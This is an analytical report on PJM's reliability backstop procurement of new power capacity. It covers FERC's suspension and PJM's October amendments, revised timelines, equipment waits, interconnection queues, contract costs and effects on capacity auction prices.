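FERC could have suspended the rules for only one day, as it often does, and let PJM choose plants while the hearing continued. No load-serving entity will owe backstop charges before June 2028, when the first plants could start, so there would probably have been time to settle the cost rules before the first bill.

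Even if the hearing had taken longer, FERC could have corrected the bills afterward. Suppose an area had been paying 30% of the full purchase and FERC decided that its share should have been 25%. At a charge of $230 per megawatt-day, the area would be due a refund of:

6,831.3 MW × 0.05 × $230 × 365 = $28.7 million a year

Other areas would have had to pay that money. A refund like this can shift the cost between groups of customers, but it can't cancel the 15-year commitments that created the cost.

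Collateral would also have been harder to postpone, because it is meant to protect PJM before the bills come due. A supplier that didn't know its share of the charge would have had trouble deciding whether a private contract for new supply was worth the price.

FERC therefore had good reason to be cautious, although its caution delayed the plan by five months. The delay also looks less harmful now than it did in September, because utilities have since lowered their demand forecasts. Buying the full 6,831 megawatts in the autumn might have committed customers until 2043 to more capacity than they would need under the new forecasts.

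### How PJM answered FERC

PJM presented its amendments at a special members' meeting on October 22 and filed them a week later.

| FERC's hearing topic | PJM's amendment | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost allocation | Base shares on firm growth in large loads since the actual 2026 peak; remove the opt-out for some municipal utilities and cooperatives | Whether states will make data centers pay |
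| Leaving PJM | A departing load-serving entity stays responsible for its charges until the commitment ends | What a departing transmission owner would owe |
| Buyers' collateral | A lower uniform rate and revised payment terms | Whether the lower rate would cover a default if auction prices fell sharply |

The first amendment is a substantial answer because it ties the charge to projects that have made commitments. The second is less clear. Troutman Energy Report says the hearing topic is the exit of transmission owners, while PJM Inside Lines says the amendment covers load-serving entities. Keeping the charge with the company that already owes it seems fairer than collecting years of payments from the owner of the lines. But a company that has left PJM may be harder to collect from, so the new rule depends more on collateral, which PJM is also lowering.

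PJM also made changes that do not directly address the hearing topics. It relaxed its rules on site control and on correcting incomplete offers, and tightened the exemption for areas that cut their peak demand. It clarified when demand reductions and small local generators or batteries can lower the purchase target. PJM probably wanted to fix these problems while it was already amending the plan.

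The Department of Energy intervened in the case in early October, as a party without a vote, to support FERC's recommendations. The department called for an "urgent procurement", with accurate and transparent information about demand, and urged PJM to comply promptly. PJM's use of firm growth partly meets the request for better information. The department also wanted large loads to be able to build, bring or buy their own capacity, which the matchmaking process and private contracts already allow.

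The companies and advocates who fought over the first filing have said little publicly about the amended one. The main published assessments are from the ICF and Jefferies analysts whom Howland cited in November.

### What FERC can do next

FERC would normally have to act by December 28, 2026, 60 days after October 29, unless PJM asked for a later effective date. If FERC did nothing, the amended rules would take effect by law.

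FERC's staff can also tell PJM that the filing is incomplete. A new sixty-day period would then start when PJM supplied the missing information, and if PJM did so in January, the deadline would fall after March 1. If FERC accepted the filing in late December, PJM would have about nine weeks to prepare.

PJM could in principle still make the purchase after a rejection, because FERC has already accepted the July version. Those rules would take effect when the suspension ended. But the parts under review could still change, so PJM would be choosing plants without knowing how it would collect the money.

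The table compares the original dates from the PJM fact sheet with the present plan:

| Step | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Developers submit offers | September 30 to October 21, 2026 | March 1 to 28, 2027 |
| PJM checks and selects offers | October 22 to December 2, 2026 | After March 28, 2027 |
| PJM sets the final target and the amount it will buy | During selection | April 28, 2027 |
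| PJM announces results | Before the December 2026 auction | May 10, 2027 |

Developers will have to submit their offers a month before PJM sets the final target, which could be anywhere from the original 6,831 megawatts to the 630 that Jefferies considers possible. Electric distributors must report their large loads before March 1, so PJM could reduce the uncertainty by publishing an estimate based on those reports before developers commit money and collateral.

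Data center companies have more time to sign contracts that lower the target. Those that received their first matches in late August have about eight months to negotiate before April 28, compared with about three under the July plan.

### What the delay means for 2028/2029

PJM's selection would have ended on December 2, almost 18 months before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins. With results on May 10, developers will have less than 13 months.

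A project loses a full delivery year only if the delay pushes its opening past June 1. The table assumes that each developer starts work when PJM makes or announces its selection:

| Time needed | Ready under the July plan | Ready under the October plan | Effect on first full delivery year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | December 2027 | May 2028 | None, still 2028/2029 |
| 15 months | March 2028 | August 2028 | Moves from 2028/2029 to 2029/2030 |
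| 44 months | August 2030 | January 2031 | None, still 2031/2032 |

The project that needs 15 months could be a battery or an upgrade to an existing plant. At an agreed price of $450 per megawatt-day, a developer with 100 accredited megawatts would lose $16.4 million by missing a year. The developer could avoid this by starting work before the results, but would bear the loss on that work if PJM chose other projects.

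The gas plant that needs 44 months now has less time to spare for construction delays, but it would not have helped in 2028/2029 under either timetable. The suspension therefore does the most harm to the quick projects that PJM ranks first.

### What it means for the next capacity auction

The auction for 2029/2030 was scheduled for December 9, 2026, according to Utility Dive. PJM does not appear to have postponed it, although the market monitor and ratepayer advocates asked it to in November.

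In its July decision, PJM (2026) planned to finalize the backstop commitments before this auction. Selected plants that could open by June 2029 would then have offered their capacity in the auction at $0. The auction is now scheduled about five months before the backstop results, so those plants will have to wait for one of the smaller follow-up auctions.

Without the backstop plants, PJM may report a larger shortage for 2029/2030. The effect on the price is less certain. If the region would have been short even with the plants, the price would probably reach the $337.83 cap either way. But if the plants would have closed the gap, the delay could raise the price of capacity for all customers in the auction.

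The new order also gives some developers a reason to skip the December auction. In its April plan, PJM excluded plants whose capacity it had already bought for a future year. If PJM applies the same rule to the March auction, a developer who sells a new battery's capacity in December could lose the chance to offer it in March.

Suppose the battery provides 100 accredited megawatts and could open in June 2029. Selling at the cap would bring in $12.3 million for one year, with no guarantee of the price after that. If PJM accepted a backstop offer at $450 per megawatt-day, the battery would bring in $16.4 million a year for 14 years. A developer who expected PJM to choose the battery would probably wait for the backstop, although PJM might buy very little.

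## Can the plan get power plants built in time?

PJM plans to announce the selected projects on May 10, 2027, too late for anyone to build a large gas plant before the 2028/2029 delivery year. Any supply the plan adds in that first year will have to come from projects that are quicker to complete. Gas plants could contribute by the June 2032 deadline, mainly those whose developers already have turbines on order.

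### Turbines, transformers and permits

Developers now wait more than five years after ordering a large gas turbine and 18 to 36 months after ordering a small one, according to Noble in *5 year waits and rising costs*. Noble manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute.

GE Vernova has the longest backlog of the three big gas turbine manufacturers. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. At its current output of 20 gigawatts a year, the company would need almost six years to work through its 116-gigawatt backlog. GE Vernova (2026) plans to produce 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030, but it also expects to have at least 125 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026.

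Siemens Energy has a shorter wait of about three years, according to *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026). The wait may be longer by May 2027, since the company's slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling up very quickly, a Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global.

A power plant also needs a large transformer to raise its voltage to that of the grid. Power Magazine reported an average wait of 144 weeks for these units, citing a mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. pv magazine USA (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers.

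BloombergNEF estimated the wait for a complete combined-cycle plant at five years in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023 (cited in Oil & Gas 360, 2026). PJM estimates 44 months. The table shows what these waits mean for a developer who places orders when PJM announces its selection.

| | Current wait | Date, if ordered or started in May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | Delivery between November 2028 and May 2030 |
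| Large gas turbine | About 3 years to more than 5 | Delivery between May 2030 and some time after May 2032 |
| Large transformer | 144 weeks to 4 years | Delivery between February 2030 and May 2031 |
| Complete combined-cycle plant | 44 months to 5 years | Opening between January 2031 and May 2032 |

The waits overlap, but a plant that took five years would still open only about three weeks before the deadline. A developer who had to wait five years for the turbine alone would miss the deadline.

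The time it takes to get permits varies with the state, the county and local opposition. Few projects in PJM's spring survey had all their permits. A developer can apply for permits while waiting for a turbine, but a lawsuit or a refusal could still use up the remaining time.

Batteries don't need turbines, and developers can typically build one within a year or two once they have the site, permits and equipment. But large batteries do need transformers, and a developer who waited for PJM's results before ordering a transformer might not receive it until 2030. The batteries most likely to help in 2028/2029 are therefore those whose developers have already bought their equipment or can get it from another project.

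### What is waiting to connect

PJM has plenty of proposed plants. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) reports that 715 of 811 project applications qualified for its new group study process. The last column below applies PJM's 2028/2029 ratings, treating all gas plants as combined-cycle and all storage as four-hour batteries.

| Type | Projects | Maximum output | Approximate accredited capacity |
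|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 147 | 99.8 GW | 78 GW |
| Storage | 314 | 60.0 GW | 35 GW |
| Nuclear | 24 | 17.3 GW | 17 GW |
| Solar | 117 | 11.8 GW | 1 GW |
| Solar with storage | 37 | 7.5 GW | – |
| Wind | 61 | 3.9 GW | – |
| Hydro and other | 15 | 1.2 GW | – |
| Total | 715 | 201.5 GW | About 131 GW for the first four types |

About 5% of that accredited capacity would cover the full 6.8-gigawatt shortage. The storage figure is probably too high. If developers built all the batteries, many would run out of charge during the same long shortage, so PJM would credit each one with less capacity.

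The larger problem is timing. PJM expects to finish this round of studies in 2028. If a gas developer waited for a connection agreement in June 2028 and then needed 44 months, the plant would open in February 2032. An earlier round, due to finish in early 2027, fits the backstop's schedule much better.

Most projects also never get built. PJM has processed more than 300 gigawatts of projects since 2020, and developers signed agreements for over 100. About 51 gigawatts still have signed agreements, but many of those projects are stalled or delayed. Developers have canceled about another 24 gigawatts. If PJM counts all these projects in the same way, roughly 25 gigawatts may have been built, about 8% of what it processed.

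The new process should have a higher success rate because developers must prove control of their sites and put down money early. Even at the old success rate, this round would yield about 17 gigawatts of maximum output, or roughly 11 gigawatts of accredited capacity, though much of that could come online after 2032.

#### The two fast tracks

PJM has also created two ways for some projects to get through the studies sooner. One, the Reliability Resource Initiative, was a one-time opening for projects that were almost ready to build, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electric Power Outlook for Pennsylvania 2025-2030* (2026). Utility Dive reported in April that it covers about 8 gigawatts.

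The Expedited Interconnection Track, which opened in July 2026, takes up to ten projects a year for two years. Twenty projects at the minimum size of 250 accredited megawatts would add 5 gigawatts. The track's three-year limit suggests that the first plants would open around 2029 or 2030.

Neither fast track guarantees a plant's income. The backstop does, but it gives no priority in the connection studies. A developer who could use both a fast track and the backstop would have a much better chance of opening a plant by 2032. But projects already on a fast track may be the ones that least need PJM's money.

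### Does a 15-year contract add plants?

PJM requires the capacity to be new, but it does not require developers to prove that they would have dropped their projects without a contract. Such a test would be hard to write, since any developer could claim to need the money.

Suppose PJM buys 1,000 accredited megawatts, and developers would have built 600 of them anyway. At an agreed price of $555 per megawatt-day and an auction price of $325, the contracts would cost about $84 million a year in top-up payments. Customers would gain only 400 megawatts that they would not otherwise have had:

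$84 million ÷ 400 MW = $210,000 a year for each added megawatt

That is two and a half times what the cost would be if all 1,000 megawatts were additional. PJM's preference for early plants increases this risk, because the developers of projects that can open first have often already spent the most.

The recent rise in construction costs is the best reason to think contracts are needed. *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (O'Leary, 2026) compares two gas plants in the region. The Guernsey plant in Ohio, which opened in 2023, cost $907 per kilowatt. East Riverside, a 3,750-megawatt Pennsylvania plant that its developer recently announced, would cost $13 billion, or $3,467 per kilowatt.

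The table spreads those costs over 30 years at 9.5%, the rate PJM uses to compare offers, and assumes both plants have a 78% accreditation rating.

| Per kilowatt of maximum output | Guernsey | East Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $907 | $3,467 |
| Yearly cost of repaying it | $92 | $353 |
| Yearly capacity revenue at $325 per megawatt-day | $93 | $93 |
| Yearly capacity revenue at $555 per megawatt-day | $158 | $158 |

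At the current price cap, capacity revenue alone could repay a plant as cheap as Guernsey, but it would cover only about a quarter of the yearly payments on East Riverside. Even at $555, East Riverside would have to earn another $195 per kilowatt each year from selling electricity. If it ran for 7,000 hours a year, it would need about $28 per megawatt-hour after paying for fuel, and more to cover its other running costs.

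A plant this expensive probably needs a long contract, but PJM's may not be enough because it covers only capacity and ends in 2043. A data center company can agree to buy the electricity as well as the capacity. PJM's contract could still persuade developers to build rather than wait if their projects are cheaper or they ordered turbines before prices rose.

The contract can't make manufacturers deliver more turbines before 2031, since they have already sold most of the turbines they will make by then. But it could lead a developer with a reserved turbine to use it in the PJM region instead of another part of the country. That would help PJM's customers, but not the country as a whole.

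### Would private buyers leave PJM anything to buy?

*PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), published by the real estate services company CBRE five days after PJM's April proposal, predicted that data centers would take most of the suitable gas plants and batteries before PJM could buy them. Less than 5 gigawatts of gas and battery projects in the queue had reported plans to open by June 2031, and another 8.7 gigawatts of gas plants had reportedly secured equipment, for a total of less than 13.7 gigawatts against a target of 15. CBRE expected PJM to be left mainly with demand reductions and small local generators and batteries.

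PJM has since changed much of what made that prediction bleak. The target fell to 6.8 gigawatts and may fall further, and developers have an extra year to open their projects. If the 8.7 gigawatts of gas plants open on time, there may be enough projects for both private buyers and PJM.

Running the two steps in parallel was also supposed to help by letting developers compare PJM's offer with a private one before committing. FERC's suspension removed most of that advantage by giving private buyers a head start of about six months.

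Private buyers can also outbid PJM. A private contract has no price limit, can include electricity, and can start whenever the two companies choose. CBRE expected developers with ready-to-build projects to have considerable pricing power. *PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement (FERC Docket ER26-3380)* (ElectronEconomics, 2026) describes a system in which the financially strongest buyers get their own supply and other customers pay for what is left.

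The problem is contracts with data centers that open too late to lower PJM's target. If the developer of a 1,000-megawatt gas plant signs with a data center that opens in 2030, PJM can no longer choose the plant's 780 megawatts of accredited capacity but still has to buy as much as before. Several such contracts could leave PJM with too few good offers even if developers were building plenty of plants.

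The region would still gain from those plants. The later data centers would at least bring supply with them, even if PJM's purchase might look like a failure. Customers relying on PJM to close the earlier gap would be worst off.

### What new supply does to auction prices

A new plant lowers the auction price only if demand doesn't grow to match it. The earlier example with three 40-megawatt plants, offered at $50, $120 and $300, shows this. Now add a new 40-megawatt plant whose owner must offer its capacity at $0:

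| Case | Demand | Offers PJM accepts | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 80 MW | $50, $120 | $120 |
| New plant only | 80 MW | $0, $50 | $50 |
| New data center only | 120 MW | $50, $120, $300 | $300 |
| Both | 120 MW | $0, $50, $120 | $120 |

When a data center adds as much power supply as it uses, other customers pay the same price as before. Synapse Energy Economics' *Making Energy More Affordable in Pennsylvania* therefore estimates household bills with the same calculation whether data centers supply their own power or are never built.

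CBRE concluded that the April plan was unlikely to lower prices, because data centers without contracts would keep competing for scarce supply in the yearly auctions. PJM's long-range forecast supports that view. It shows peak demand growing by 65.7 gigawatts in ten years, which would raise the need for supply by about 6.2 accredited gigawatts a year, including reserves. The full purchase would cover only 13 months of that growth.

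However, prices could be much higher without the new plants. The price cap applies only through the 2029/2030 auction, and most gas plants from the purchase would open later. If the cap ended while PJM was still short of supply, the price could rise to the top of the demand curve, which was about $555 in the latest simulation.

The purchase would not need to lower prices much to pay for itself. Buying 6,831 megawatts at $555 costs $1.38 billion a year, and the July 2026 auction bought about 138,318 megawatts:

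6,831.3 MW × $555 ÷ 138,317.8 MW = $27 per megawatt-day

If the new plants kept the auction price $27 lower than it would otherwise be, customers as a group would save as much as the plants cost. Not every customer would break even, because those in areas with no share of the backstop charge would get the lower price without paying for the contracts.

### The Pennsylvania study

In September 2026, Pennsylvania's utility commission published a study by Synapse and two other firms of how often the region might run short of power. The researchers used one model to project which plants would open and close through 2040, and another to test whether supply would meet demand through 2030. They compared three scenarios:

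| Scenario | Data centers | Supply | Days with a shortage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No New Data Centers | None built after 2026 | – | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Reference | PJM's January 2026 forecast | Gradually improves | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More than PJM forecasts | Remains constrained | 13.20 |

PJM's standard allows a shortage on one day per decade. In the reference scenario, the region has shortages at a rate of about six days per decade and misses the standard every year from 2027 to 2030. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, compared this to "running the grid at the red line" in The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace with data center* (2026). A day counts as a shortage whether the region is short 10 megawatts or 10,000, so these figures do not show how many homes would lose power.

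The worst case depends on an extreme surge in demand. According to the study that the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission published, data centers would add over 200 terawatt-hours of yearly demand between 2029 and 2030, more than all of Pennsylvania used in 2025. Spread evenly over a year, that is an average of:

200,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 22,800 MW

PJM forecasts that large loads will add about 9,000 megawatts over the two years from 2026 to 2028. Companies seem unlikely to connect more than twice that in a single year while turbines, transformers and power lines are scarce. The figure of 13 days is a useful warning about what happens if demand far outruns supply, but it is not a likely outcome for 2030.

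O'Leary of the Ohio River Valley Institute, a research group, also questions the reference scenario. The energy analytics firm Enverus forecasts about half as much growth in peak demand by 2046 as PJM does, and the two forecasts differ most over the next five years. If only half of PJM's forecast large-load growth to summer 2028 occurred, the 2028/2029 shortage would fall from 6,831 to about 2,600 megawatts.

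That is a serious objection, especially since utilities lowered their forecasts after the study's demand figures were fixed. O'Leary's other argument, that PJM already holds a 20% reserve for such concerns, is weaker because the reserve covers extreme weather and plant failures, and PJM has secured a reserve of only 14.7% for 2028/2029.

The study's reference scenario assumes no further policy action, so it shows how large the problem might be but not how much the backstop procurement would help.

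### What could arrive sooner

Data centers that can cut their use offer the fastest way to shrink the gap, because many already have backup generators. PJM counts each megawatt of reliable cuts at peak demand as 0.94 accredited megawatts, so closing the full gap would take:

6,831 MW ÷ 0.9401 = 7,266 MW of cuts

That is about 80% of the growth in large loads that PJM forecasts from 2026 to 2028, which is probably too much to expect from voluntary agreements. If the gap were only 630 megawatts, cuts of 670 megawatts, or about 7% of the growth, would close it. Two or three large campuses could cut that much.

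These cuts would cost far less than a new plant if shortages lasted a few hours, but they would be harder to sustain over several cold days. They would also leave the region with no new plants for the 2030s. Companies that pay other customers to cut their use face similar limits, although CBRE notes that they avoid the connection queue and could start well before 2031.

Batteries are the next quickest large-scale option. Synapse Energy Economics' *Using Advanced Energy Technologies to Support Resource Adequacy in PJM*, a study for the trade group Advanced Energy United, argues that storage, renewable energy, demand reductions and better use of power lines can often come online before new gas plants. The group's members sell many of these technologies, but the long waits for gas turbines support the study's claim about speed. Batteries that share an existing grid connection could be especially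 quick, but PJM's rule on maximum output excludes most of them from the backstop.

Small gas turbines are another possibility. Noble reports that 70% of the turbines sold worldwide in 2025 were under 100 megawatts, and some data center developers now build in steps of 20 to 40 megawatts, which suits small turbines. A turbine delivered in 18 months could be running by 2029, and it could run through a long cold spell if it had fuel. Small turbines usually burn more gas per megawatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant, so they suit covering shortages better than running all year.

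Upgrades to existing plants need no new site and often little new grid equipment. But the July 2026 auction brought in only 208 megawatts of them, even at the highest price PJM allowed. A 15-year commitment may attract more, because owners could recover their costs over a longer period. At the July pace, upgrades would meet only a third of even the 630-megawatt target.
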